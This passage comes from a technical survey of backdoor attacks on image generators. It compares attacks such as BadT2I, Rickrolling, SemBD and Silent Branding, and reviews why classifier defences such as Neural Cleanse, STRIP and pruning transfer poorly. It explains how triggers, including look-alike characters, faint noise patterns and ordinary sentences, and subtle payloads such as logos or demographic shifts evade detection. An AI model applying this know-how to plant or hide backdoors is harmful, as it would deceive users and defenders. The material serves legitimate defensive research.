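The same calculation with SSIM gives 71%, so "anonymous" does seem to have made the target appear for most clean captions, even if 78% is slightly too high.

The researchers explain the difference by how much each trigger changes the text encoder's output, which they measured using the cosine similarity between the vectors for a caption with and without the trigger. If the vectors are nearly the same, the denoiser receives nearly the same input for triggered and clean captions, and it tends to produce the target equally often for both. Adding "anonymous" to a Pokémon caption changes the vectors very little. Adding it to captions in a set of face images changes them more, and there 2.0% of clean outputs were close to the "hacker" picture, compared with 80.9% of triggered outputs.

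A trigger that the model cannot distinguish may also fail by rarely producing the target. When the target was the cat, the trigger "anonymous" produced close matches for only 22.9% of triggered Pokémon captions and 17.7% of clean ones. Both rates are below the doubtful baseline, so the backdoor hardly worked. The FID was 64.50, far better than the 183.95 for the "hacker" target, because a backdoor that rarely activates does less harm to clean outputs than one that activates all the time.

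FID clearly identifies the worst triggers in the table, but smaller increases are hard to interpret. Under the assumptions above, false activation in about 3% of outputs would cause the rise from 49.94 to 56.88 for "latte coffee", but so could a slight loss of picture quality. Only the distances to the target, or the pictures themselves, can distinguish the two.

### Checking clean outputs prompt by prompt

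Three other measures keep each picture tied to its prompt. The first, LPIPS, compares two pictures through the features of a pretrained image network. If f and f̂ are the features of the two pictures at layer l and position (h, w), then

LPIPS = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) · Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (f_lhw − f̂_lhw)‖²

where H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer, and the weights w_l come from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. To test a backdoored text-to-image model, an evaluator gives it and the clean model the same prompt and the same starting noise. Identical pictures score 0.

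The CLIP score on clean prompts measures how well each picture matches its prompt. Lin and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 captions from COCO. They also had GPT-4o judge accuracy, using the same kind of questions as the preservation rate, but covering the whole prompt. For "three black dogs running on the beach", the questions are whether the picture contains a dog, three dogs, three black dogs, and a beach. Accuracy is the share of "yes" answers. A picture of two black dogs on a beach would score 50%, because the answers about three dogs and three black dogs would be "no".

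These are the results on clean prompts for the five attacks that replace dogs with cats:

| Attack | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score | Accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 18.44 | 0.0055 | 27.36 | 84.3% |
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 0.1783 | 27.32 | 83.0% |
| Rickrolling | 19.25 | 0.1745 | 27.02 | 83.4% |
| BadT2I, object version | 17.95 | 0.2133 | 27.30 | 83.9% |
| DreamBooth | 38.25 | 0.5877 | 24.37 | 70.9% |

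Textual inversion has by far the lowest LPIPS because it only learns a vector for a new word, so a prompt without that word gives almost the same picture as before. DreamBooth changes the model's weights and has the worst results on all four measures. Lin and colleagues conclude that changing fewer weights is the better choice for an attacker.

The benchmark gives no scores for a clean model, but textual inversion is a good substitute because its outputs are nearly the same as a clean model's. Its scores suggest that a clean model would have an FID of about 18.4 and an accuracy of about 84%. EvilEdit and BadT2I have slightly better FIDs than this estimate, even though their images differ noticeably from a clean model's. DreamBooth's accuracy is about 13 points below the estimate, which is a real loss for users.

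A high LPIPS does not always mean that the generator works less well. The patch version of BadT2I scored 0.3099, so its clean outputs had changed more than those of any other attack in the table except DreamBooth. Its accuracy was still 84.5%, and its images followed the prompts about as well as before.

The choice of judge also affects this measurement. Lin and colleagues also measured accuracy with a ready-made image classifier, which recognised the right object in 51.7% of clean outputs from textual inversion and 48.5% of those from DreamBooth. This gap of about three points reflects little of the damage measured with GPT-4o. BadT2I scored higher than textual inversion, at 54.0%. The classifier checks for only one object and misses it about half the time in pictures that are nearly the same as a clean model's, so small differences between its scores mean little.

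A low enough average LPIPS can put a limit on how often false activation occurs. If every picture with the payload differs from the clean model's picture by at least 0.5, an average of 0.0055 means that at most 1.1% of the outputs can contain the payload, since LPIPS is never negative. The same calculation for EvilEdit allows up to 36%, which is too loose a limit to be useful. The individual values would be more useful than the average, because an evaluator could sort the pairs of pictures and look at the ones that differ most. Both checks require a copy of the clean model.

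The CLIP score and GPT-4o's accuracy do not need the clean model, but they only test whether the image contains the requested content. A clean prompt for three black dogs on a beach might produce that scene with the attacker's logo in the corner. GPT-4o would still answer "yes" to all four questions, giving an accuracy of 100%. False activation lowers the accuracy only if the payload removes or alters something the user asked for, such as by replacing a dog with a cat.

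An evaluator who knows the target can fix this by checking for the payload on clean prompts as well as triggered ones. The benchmark already includes suitable questions for its judge, such as "Does this image contain any cat?". The clean model's rate of positive answers matters even more here than it does for triggered prompts. InstructBLIP flagged nudity in 0.3% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's ordinary pictures. A rate like that would give about 30 positive answers in 10,000 images, while a false activation rate of 1 in 1,000 would add only about 10.

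## Four meanings of stealth

Papers call a backdoor attack stealthy when the backdoored model passes the tests a user would normally run, when its trigger looks harmless, when nothing inside the model looks unusual, or when its payload is something nobody would think to look for. Attackers often choose such a payload, and an evaluator who doesn't know what the payload is can't check clean outputs for it. An attack can have one of these four properties without the others.

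| What looks normal | Who might notice a problem | In a classifier | In an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean inputs | A user testing the model | Clean accuracy hardly changes | Clean pictures are about as good and as varied as before |
| Weights and activations | Anyone who has the model's files | No unusual structure or neurons | The same |
| Trigger | Anyone who sees the input | A sticker, or a change too faint to see | Faint noise, a look-alike character or an ordinary sentence |
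| Payload | Anyone who sees the output | Always one of the usual labels | Anything from an obviously wrong picture to one that fits the prompt |

Payload stealth is hardly a separate concern for classifiers, because the label itself never looks odd. Only someone who knows what a traffic sign really shows can tell that the label "speed limit" is wrong, and in a self-driving car nobody may be looking at the sign. An image generator shows its output to the person who wrote the prompt, so the attacker also has to consider what that person will see.

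### Passing ordinary tests

A backdoored generator can pass a test based on FID, but could it pass every possible test of its clean outputs? Rawat and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that it can't if four conditions hold:

- Ordinary sampling could produce the trigger inputs, however rarely.
- Every target picture differs from every normal picture by at least some minimum distance.
- The generator is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the picture.
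- Every trigger input produces a target picture.

Suppose a generator of handwritten digits draws a devil's face from one trigger input. Because the generator is continuous, all inputs in some small region around the trigger produce pictures too close to the devil's face to be normal digits. Ordinary sampling has some chance of landing in that region, so the generator must sometimes draw an abnormal picture for a user who doesn't know about the trigger.

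The proposition has no counterpart for classifiers, because their target label is always a normal output. It also does not apply to a generator whose target is a horse or a dark-skinned doctor, because the clean model already generates those, so the second condition fails. A normal-looking payload therefore makes it easier for the model to pass tests as well.

Even when the proposition applies, the chance of an abnormal picture may be too small to help a defender. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator whose input is a list of 128 random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The trigger consists entirely of positive numbers, and the backdoor spills over so badly that every all-positive input gives an abnormal picture. The probability of drawing such an input is

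(1/2)¹²⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹

A defender who had inspected a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing an abnormal one.

Rawat and colleagues also tested this by generating a million pictures from each of several backdoored models and finding the one closest to the devil's face. The squared distance was 1,078 for the clean CIFAR-10 generator, 1,069 for a backdoored version made by retraining it, and 1,078 for one made by adding new units to it. Two attacks that trained a generator from scratch produced closer pictures, at distances of 857 and 337. Even 337 is far from a copy, since the same models came within about 2 of the target when given the trigger. The search used the devil's face as a reference, which a real defender might not have. A defender who suspects a particular target can do better than random sampling by using an optimiser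 to search for inputs that produce it.

An attacker can make spillover even rarer by choosing a trigger far outside the usual range, such as the −100 that Salem and colleagues used. Rawat and colleagues warn that this may leave unusual weights or biases in the generator's first layers, which someone inspecting the model could find.

### Internals that look normal

The attack that is hardest to detect from the outputs is one of the easiest to find by inspecting the model. An attacker can combine a clean generator with a second one that produces the target, and add a switch that selects the second when the input is a trigger. All clean outputs are then unchanged. Proposition 2 doesn't apply, because the switch makes the generator discontinuous. But anyone who inspects the model's structure will see two parallel paths and a branch. Gu and colleagues had ruled out the same two-network design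 for classifiers. Users who can reach the generator only through a web service can't see its structure, and in that case Rawat and colleagues consider the attack virtually undetectable.

Rawat and colleagues' less obvious attacks involve a similar compromise. One adds new units to a clean generator and leaves the original weights alone. On CIFAR-10, the altered generator's clean pictures differed from the original's by an average squared distance of only 0.003, compared with 1.3 for an attack that retrained every layer but kept a standard architecture. However, the new units are mostly unconnected to the old ones, which leaves conspicuous blocks of zeros in the weight matrices. On StyleGAN, a large generator of faces, this approach added 4.7 million parameters, an increase of about 18%.

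A backdoor can also show in the activity of a model's neurons. In classifiers, researchers have found neurons that respond strongly to triggered images and are otherwise fairly inactive. Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in diffusion models. In a model attacked with BadDiffusion, some neurons were much more active at the start of generation when the noise contained the trigger. In a text-to-image model attacked with DreamBooth, the neurons behaved more alike at first, and clearer differences appeared only as generation went on. Both comparisons used the real trigger, so they show that the backdoor leaves traces but not that a defender without the trigger could find them.

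### Triggers that look harmless

A trigger needs to look harmless only to whoever sees the input. Gu and colleagues' yellow Post-it was in plain view, but few people would take a sticky note on a stop sign for an attack. For text prompts, *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) uses triggers such as a non-Latin letter that looks like the Latin one it replaces, so a person reading the prompt sees nothing wrong. The letter still has a different character code, so a simple filter that rejects or converts unexpected alphabets would stop this kind of trigger. Users rarely type such a letter by accident, so the attacker has to get it into their prompts, perhaps by publishing prompts for people to copy.

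For triggers in the starting noise, it is less clear what "harmless-looking" means, because hardly anyone looks at noise. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, replaced the grey boxes and eyeglasses of earlier attacks with a faint pattern that a program designs. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the diffusion model fixed and adjust the trigger so that triggered noise produces something closer to the target picture. No value in the trigger may exceed a set limit, which keeps it faint.
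2. Keep the trigger fixed and train the model on both clean and triggered noise.

One version draws a new trigger each time from a normal distribution centred on the learned pattern, so a defender can't search for one fixed pattern. However, as the paper's formula is written, the triggered noise has twice the variance of ordinary noise. Both look like static to a person, but a program could tell them apart by computing their variance.

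Invisibility matters more when the input is a photograph. Li and colleagues also attacked a model that fills in a missing part of a picture according to a text instruction. Their trigger is a faint change to the rest of the photograph, and it makes the model return the target picture regardless of the instruction. The trigger has to be zero in the missing part, because every pixel there should be black and any change would be visible.

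It is unclear whether making a noise trigger invisible weakens the attack. Lin and colleagues compared four attacks that don't use text prompts, and Li and colleagues' attack, listed as InviBackdoor, had the worst mean MSE and the worst FID. Lin and colleagues treat these results as the performance of an invisible trigger, but they describe the trigger used for this attack as a grey box. If that description is right, the results don't show how an invisible trigger performs.

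UIBDiffusion, an attack by Han and colleagues, is evidence that a faint trigger can work well. Its trigger is based on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns of faint noise that make an image classifier mislabel most pictures. Han and colleagues trained a network to produce a version suited to diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changed no value in an image by more than 0.04, whereas an earlier visible trigger changed values by up to 0.47. Triggered outputs had a mean MSE of 0.0005 from the target, and the FID on clean noise was 19.77.

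A noise trigger can't be arbitrarily faint, however, because the model itself has to distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise. If the trigger is a fixed pattern δ added to standard normal noise, the best possible detector depends only on the pattern's length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values. To activate on 99% of triggered inputs and at most 1% of ordinary ones, a model needs

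‖δ‖ ≥ 2.33 + 2.33 ≈ 4.65

That is about 0.08 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A person could not see the pattern, but a program designed to look for it could detect it easily. Han and colleagues report a length of 1.80 for their trigger on stamped images. Since their attack worked every time and clean outputs stayed good, the trigger they added to the noise was probably stronger than 1.80, or on a different scale.

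Attackers can also use a trigger that is visible and means what it appears to mean. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, defined their trigger as a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Their attack, SemBD, edits the cross-attention layers so that any sentence with this meaning activates the backdoor. They implanted it using 11 wordings and tested it on 100 new ones written by GPT-5, all of which activated the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5. These prompts contain no suspicious words or characters for a filter to remove.

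This flexibility makes false activation harder to avoid. SemBD works on new wordings because similar sentences get similar vectors, and sentences with nearly the right meaning get similar vectors too. Training therefore includes a penalty for responding to fragments of the trigger sentences. Without the penalty, 77.8% of such fragments activated the backdoor, and with it, 3.0% did. In a separate test, the rate was higher for prompts that left out one element of the meaning:

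| What the prompt lacks | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| The action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| The object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| The scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Everything (an unrelated prompt) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Someone who asks for a cat chasing a butterfly, without mentioning a garden, might therefore activate the backdoor by accident. Other users will type the full trigger without knowing it is one. Whether they notice anything depends on the payload.

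The payload also affected how easily Chen, Jiang and colleagues could hide SemBD from detectors that analyse cross-attention. One such detector caught 98% of triggered prompts when the target picture showed a single thing but 2% when it showed several related things, although the trigger was just as natural in both cases.

### Payloads that look harmless

Suppose three backdoored models share the trigger phrase "on a sunny day", and a user types "a doctor reading a chart on a sunny day".

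- The first model returns a fixed picture of a cat. The user knows straight away that something is wrong.
- The second draws the doctor, with a small logo on a coffee mug. The user may not notice it, or may take it for decoration, but could become suspicious when the same logo appears on a bag in the next picture.
- The third draws an ordinary doctor. The only change is that 70% of its doctors are men, compared with 50% for the clean model. Nothing is wrong with any of the pictures, however closely the user looks.

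The third backdoor shows only in a count. Suppose a tester knows that the clean rate is p₀ and wants to detect a change to p₁. With the usual 5% significance level (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of independent pictures needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

| Change in the rate | Pictures needed if the clean rate is known | Pictures needed from each model if it is not |
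|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 47 | 93 |
| 50% to 55% | About 780 | About 1,560 |

Detecting a change a quarter of the size takes nearly 17 times as many pictures. That means 780 pictures of doctors, and few people generate and count that many.

The attacks by Naseh and colleagues made much larger changes. One raised the share of doctors shown with dark skin from 18.2% to 80.8%. A tester who knew the trigger, the feature and the clean rate would need only four pictures to detect this change. At least three of the four would show a dark-skinned doctor about 2% of the time with the clean model and 83% of the time with the backdoored one. The tester would need about 30 pictures to detect a smaller change, in how often pictures of Chinese people eating showed old people.

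A real tester knows neither the trigger nor the feature. Naseh and colleagues chose two-word triggers so that a defender would have to try combinations. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs or adjectives make a million pairs, and generating 47 pictures for each would take 47 million pictures. The tester would also have to decide which features to count. Testing 100 features at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms per pair in a model with no backdoor. Checking how well the pictures match their prompts doesn't help. For the doctors, the average CLIP score, which measures this match, was 20.1 with the backdoor and 20.2 without it.

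But the backdoor also responds partly to each word alone, which makes the search much easier. The word "doctor" without "reading" raised the share of dark-skinned people from 16.6% to 33.9%, a change that about 43 pictures would reveal. Testing 2,000 single words with 43 pictures each would take 86,000 pictures instead of 47 million. In another attack, the word "professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%. Naseh and colleagues reduced this effect by adding unbiased training pictures for each word. In their attack that added a yellow wall to pictures of presidents writing, "president" alone raised the rate of yellow walls by just one percentage point.

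Logos are easier to catch because an unfamiliar logo should never appear. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) poisoned training pictures by blending a logo into objects in them and leaving the captions unchanged. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. But the lack of a trigger makes it a good test of payload stealth, because every user is exposed to the payload and the attack stays hidden only if they don't notice it.

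They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on two sets of poisoned pictures, one of varied scenes and one of tarot cards, and used a detector to find the logo in new pictures.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Outputs with the logo, varied scenes | Outputs with the logo, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Standard measures barely changed. The CLIP score for the varied scenes fell from 0.314 to 0.313, and the tarot pictures' similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872. When Jang and colleagues showed people the poisoned training pictures one at a time, mixed with originals, few noticed the manipulation.

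Repetition makes the logo detectable. If it appears in 45% of outputs, a user who generates ten pictures has a 98% chance of getting at least two with the logo. If it appears in 10.5%, the chance is 28%. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could spot the repeated logo when they showed it several training pictures together and asked about the set, although they give only examples and no detection rate. A person or program can make this comparison without a clean model, since two appearances of the same unknown symbol are already suspicious.

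Stealth is harder to judge when a backdoor inserts a famous brand. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used backdoors that turn requests for a burger, a coffee or a drink into pictures with McDonald's, Starbucks or Coca-Cola branding. These changes were deliberately extreme, to test ways of measuring bias. A model with a milder backdoor would be difficult to distinguish from a clean one, which probably puts a familiar logo on some coffee cups anyway.

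### A subtler payload is also harder to score

The qualities that keep users from noticing a payload also make it difficult for researchers to measure.

| Payload | What a user needs to notice it | What an evaluator needs to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cat picture | One picture | The target picture and an MSE threshold |
| Small logo | A careful look, or a few pictures | A reference logo and a detector |
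| Demographic shift | Dozens or hundreds of pictures and the clean rate | A judge, the clean rate and a large set of prompts |

The detector makes mistakes even with a reference logo. Jang and colleagues asked people to check pictures in which it had found the logo, and they agreed with the detector in 85% of cases. These people had seen the logo and knew to look for it, so an ordinary user would probably miss it more often. They checked only pictures the detector had flagged, so we don't know how many logos it missed. The true rate could therefore be lower or higher than the reported 45%.

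Naseh and colleagues compared their vision-language judge, LLaVA, with human raters. For the dark-skin attack, the success rate was 87.4% by LLaVA's judgements and 89.0% by the humans', and the two agreed on 97.6% of the pictures. For the attack that puts a top hat on Einstein, both rates were 73.4%, but LLaVA and the humans disagreed on 9.6% of the pictures. The overall rate was reliable in this case because the disagreements cancelled out exactly, but the individual judgements were less reliable, and the mistakes might not cancel for another model or feature.

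The judge's question can also be broader than the target. For the doctors, Naseh and colleagues asked LLaVA whether it saw a dark-skinned person, without specifying the doctor, so a picture of a pale doctor with a dark-skinned patient should get a "yes". Subtracting the clean model's rate of "yes" answers removes some of this error, but not all if the backdoor also changes the patients.

Judging errors matter most when the change is small. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of pictures that have the feature and 90% of those that don't. A real change from 50% to 55% then looks like a change from 50% to 54%, and the number of pictures needed to detect it rises from about 780 to about 1,220. The same judge could still measure almost perfectly how often a backdoor produces a fixed cat picture, because the clean model would hardly ever produce anything resembling it.

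Researchers therefore have a practical reason to study strong payloads. They can also show readers the effect of a strong payload in a pair of pictures, which they could not do for a five-point change in the share of male doctors. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a framework for detecting and reducing backdoored biases, illustrates its results with pairs of pictures in which stereotypical details are present before treatment and mostly gone afterwards.

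The attacker also has to measure the payload, but this is easier for them than for the defender. The attacker already knows the trigger, the feature and the clean rate, so they can check that a five-point change has worked with about 780 pictures. The defender may have to check that many pictures for every combination of trigger and feature they can think of.

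## Why defences built for classifiers fail on generators

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed several ways to find or remove a backdoor in a classifier without knowing its trigger or target. Lin and colleagues write that these defences can't be applied directly to diffusion models, which work differently and have more varied targets. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the properties that the defences use, such as the boundaries between classes and patterns of activation. That is a fair description of the defences as published, but each relies on its own assumption, and some of these assumptions hold for generators much better than others.

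### A short list of possible targets

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for a shortcut to a label. Making an ordinary traffic-sign classifier call every sign a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the images. If the classifier has a sticker backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough. The defence works like this:

1. Choose a label y and search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to clean images from the other classes.
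2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches, and suspect any label whose patch is unusually small.

In the usual form of the search, a program adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines the pixels that the pattern covers, to minimise

average loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), y) + λ · |m|

The loss is small when the classifier f returns y, |m| is the size of the mask, and a larger λ favours smaller patches. The comparison then uses an anomaly index:

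index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), which tests the method on classifiers trained on generated pictures, gives the usual rule that an index above 2 means a backdoor.

CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so it needs ten searches. Suppose the patches cover 12, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64 and 66 pixels. The median is 59 and the MAD is 4, so the 12-pixel patch has an index of about 7.9. None of the others exceeds 1.2.

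Ten searches on a CIFAR-10 classifier cover every label the attacker could have chosen. To run the same search on a generator, the defender has to replace y with a picture. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different pictures. The defender could search for a list of suspected pictures, but finding nothing would rule out only the pictures on that list.

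Comparing sizes also fails for generators. A clean CIFAR-10 generator already draws horses but never draws Mickey Mouse, so getting a horse should take a much smaller change to the noise than getting Mickey Mouse, even though the generator has no backdoor.

Defenders can still list the possible targets in some cases. A defender could attach a classifier to a CIFAR-10 generator and, for each of the ten classes, search for a pattern in the starting noise that makes every output belong to that class. This search might well find TrojDiff's backdoor that produces horses, but it would miss the ones that produce handwritten digits and Mickey Mouse, which belong to none of the ten classes.

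*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does without the list and instead searches for a trigger that makes the outputs resemble one another, whatever they show. This suits a backdoor that produces a fixed picture, but not one that makes more doctors dark-skinned, because the pictures still vary.

The search is also harder when the trigger is in the prompt. It improves a candidate trigger through small changes, which is possible with pixels or noise, but there is no word halfway between "latte" and "fedora". A program can adjust the text encoder's output vectors instead, but the result may not correspond to anything a user could type.

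Neural Cleanse can fail on classifiers as well. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) presents an attack on classifiers that uses a trigger spread over the whole image and varying between images. Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed patch, so its anomaly index stayed below 2. The defender searched for the right target but the wrong kind of trigger, so a better search might succeed, whereas with a generator the defender may never search for the right target.

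### An answer that survives blending

STRIP, also from 2019, checks inputs as they arrive. It relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. For each incoming image, a program

1. blends the image with several random clean images,
2. gives each blend to the classifier and records the probability pᵢ of each label i,
3. computes the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and averages it over the blends,
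4. rejects the image if the average is unusually low.

Entropy measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. With ten labels, it ranges from 0 to 3.32 bits. A clean photograph of a dog, blended with a ship, might get 50% for dog, 30% for ship and 20% for truck, an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the photograph contains a trigger that still works after blending, the classifier might give 99% to the target label and split the rest evenly among the other nine, an entropy of 0.11 bits.

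An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger that doesn't dominate the image. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reports an attack that produces backdoored classifiers with entropies similar to those of clean models.

A generator that returns only a picture gives no label probabilities, so the program cannot compute the formula. Blending the inputs is less of a problem. If ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws of standard normal noise, then (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2 is also standard normal noise. If the first draw contains a trigger δ, the blend contains δ/√2, which is about 71% of the trigger's original strength. To blend a prompt, the tester can add random words.

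The tester can also replace entropy with a measure of how similar the pictures are, as UFID, a detector for diffusion models, does. If the backdoor's target is one fixed picture, a triggered prompt should return that picture whatever words the tester adds, while the pictures from a clean prompt should vary. Chen and colleagues, who compared SemBD with older attacks, found that UFID caught 86% of triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion, which had a fixed picture as its target, but only 20% to 47% for most of the other attacks. UFID also flagged 19% of prompts with a clean model, so the lowest of these detection rates is barely above the false alarm rate.

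The method is less suited to object targets, and a better measure of similarity would not fix this. Suppose a tester adds unrelated phrases to "three black dogs". A clean model will draw dogs nearly every time, and a model with a dog-to-cat backdoor will draw cats just as consistently if the prompt contains the trigger. STRIP works on classifiers because a clean image usually loses its label when another image covers part of it. A good text-to-image model keeps drawing what the user asked for, so its pictures are consistent even without a backdoor.

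A defence can use label entropy again when a classifier processes the generator's output. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes DIFF2, an attack on diffusion models that act as purifiers. A purifier adds noise to an image and then removes it, which should also remove any adversarial changes before the image reaches a classifier. DIFF2 trains the purifier to preserve a trigger that misleads the classifier.

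To detect the attack, Li and colleagues added noise to 100 clean images until almost nothing of them remained, then denoised them and classified the results. A clean purifier should produce images from many classes. A backdoored one may produce images that contain the trigger, and the classifier gives those images the attacker's label, so the entropy of the labels is lower. The researchers repeated this test five times on each of 10 clean and 10 backdoored models.

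The entropies differed clearly when the attacker wanted one particular label, but they overlapped when the attacker wanted any wrong label. Li and colleagues also expect the method to fail if the trigger doesn't mislead the classifier by itself. Even when it works, the method measures entropy over a hundred outputs, so it can reveal a backdoored model but, unlike STRIP, can't tell a user whether a particular input has a trigger.

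### Poisoned examples that stand apart within a label

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, search the training data for poisoned images. Both train a classifier on the suspect data and then examine one label at a time, using the features that the network computes for each image just before it assigns a label. If the attacker has put stickered stop signs among the images labelled "speed limit", the network gives all of them that label, but it recognises the real speed-limit signs by their numbers and the stop signs by their stickers.

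Activation clustering divides the features for each label into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, or clearly separate from it, the defender inspects or removes it and retrains the classifier. Spectral signatures uses the direction in which the features for a label vary most. If hᵢ is the feature vector of image i, μ the average for the label and v that direction, the image's score is

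((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains.

A short calculation shows why both methods need labels. If a share ε of the images in a group is displaced from the rest by a distance D, the variance in that direction rises by

ε(1 − ε) · D²

Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 and the displacement is 10. Among 1,000 images labelled "speed limit", 100 poisoned ones add 9 to the variance, which makes the direction easy to find. If the defender pools those images with 9,000 clean images of other signs, the poisoned share falls to 1% and the added variance to 0.99. Differences between kinds of sign could easily add more variance than that.

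When a face generator is trained on pictures alone, all the faces form one group. Text-to-image models also learn from captions, but most captions are unique, so grouping by caption would leave most groups with a single picture and no outliers. The defender could instead group pictures by a word in their captions. Pictures of cats would then stand out among those captioned "dog". This might catch BiBadDiff, which Lin and colleagues describe as pairing some training pictures with the wrong text.

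It would be less useful against an attack whose pictures match their captions. In the attacks by Naseh and colleagues, a poisoned picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading accurately illustrates the caption "a doctor reading". If most pictures with that caption were poisoned, the clean ones would be the outliers. The logos in the Silent Branding attack also leave the captions accurate, though their repetition might make them detectable.

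Choosing the features is a more practical problem. In a classifier, the obvious choice is the set computed for each image just before the label. A diffusion model computes different features at each of up to 1,000 steps, and they depend on the noise. The defender could pick some steps and average over several draws of noise, or use features from a separate network such as CLIP.

Defenders can detect fixed-image attacks more simply, by searching the training data for duplicates. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would pair 5,000 of them with the same target picture, which the search would find without any labels. However, an attacker who supplies a finished model can keep the training data private. Without that data, activation clustering and spectral signatures don't work on classifiers either.

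### A backdoor in a few separate neurons

If a few neurons hold the backdoor and do little else, a defender can remove them without knowing the target. In fine-pruning (2018), the defender looks for them among the neurons that clean images barely activate. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the pruning stage. The defender ranks the neurons by their average activation on clean images, then removes them one at a time, least active first, until accuracy on a validation set falls below a chosen limit. After pruning, the defender trains the remaining network a little more on clean data.

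Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from 2021, looks for neurons that are easy to disturb. For neuron k, with weights w and bias b, it changes the output to

σ((1 + δₖ) · w·h + (1 + ξₖ) · b)

where h is the input from the previous layer, σ the activation function, and δₖ and ξₖ small changes. The defender

1. finds the changes, within a set limit, that cause the most mistakes on clean images,
2. gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, and adjusts these values so that the network makes few mistakes with or without the changes,
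3. removes the neurons with the lowest values.

The idea is that such changes often make a backdoored classifier give every image the target label, as though each contained the trigger, so the neurons responsible are good candidates for removal.

#### The test on BadDiffusion

Chou and colleagues tested the first part of this idea on their own attack in 2022. They disturbed the weights of backdoored CIFAR-10 generators and used mean squared error (MSE) to measure how close the resulting pictures came to the attacker's target. A low MSE meant the disturbance had revealed the target. They didn't test whether pruning would remove the backdoor.

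The method needed changes before it would run. Relative changes to the weights, as in the formula, made the training gradients explode, so Chou and colleagues used absolute ones. They also replaced the optimiser. They then reported that the MSE "explodes" when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002. These are their results over five epochs:

| Poison rate | Learning rate | Lowest MSE | MSE after the last epoch |
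|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00005 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.106 |
| 5% | 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| 20% | 0.00005 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 20% | 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| 20% | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.106 |
| 50% | 0.00005 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.106 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.071 | 0.106 |

"Explodes" overstates some of these results. Doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 roughly quadrupled the lowest MSE at a 5% poison rate but hardly changed it at 20%. In a comparison of three limits on the size of the disturbance, the lowest MSEs at a 5% poison rate ranged from 0.016 to 0.056 with the smaller learning rate and from 0.027 to 0.060 with the larger one.

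The last column shows a more serious problem. Five of the nine runs ended at exactly 0.106, which suggests that the models had all begun to return the same image. In the one case Chou and colleagues show, that image is black. A defender would have had to stop earlier, but couldn't use the MSE to decide when, because calculating it requires the target. They could look at the images after each epoch, and might recognise something at an MSE of 0.013. The test has no clean model for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the resemblance came from the backdoor.

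#### The test on DIFF2

Li and colleagues applied ANP to a purifier with the DIFF2 backdoor and measured how well it removed the backdoor. They generously gave the defender the whole clean dataset. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the ASR fell below 20% only when the accuracy on clean images had fallen below 25%. At 0.0002, the ASR was almost zero, but the accuracy was about 10%.

They attribute this to entanglement. DIFF2 trains the purifier to restore clean and triggered images in much the same way, so both tasks may use the same neurons. That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. With ten equally common classes, a purifier that turned every image into the same black square would give 10% accuracy. Its targeted ASR would also be zero unless the classifier gave black squares the target label. ANP may therefore have destroyed the purifier, just as it made Chou and colleagues' generators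 collapse, whether or not the backdoor used separate neurons.

#### Later pruning tests

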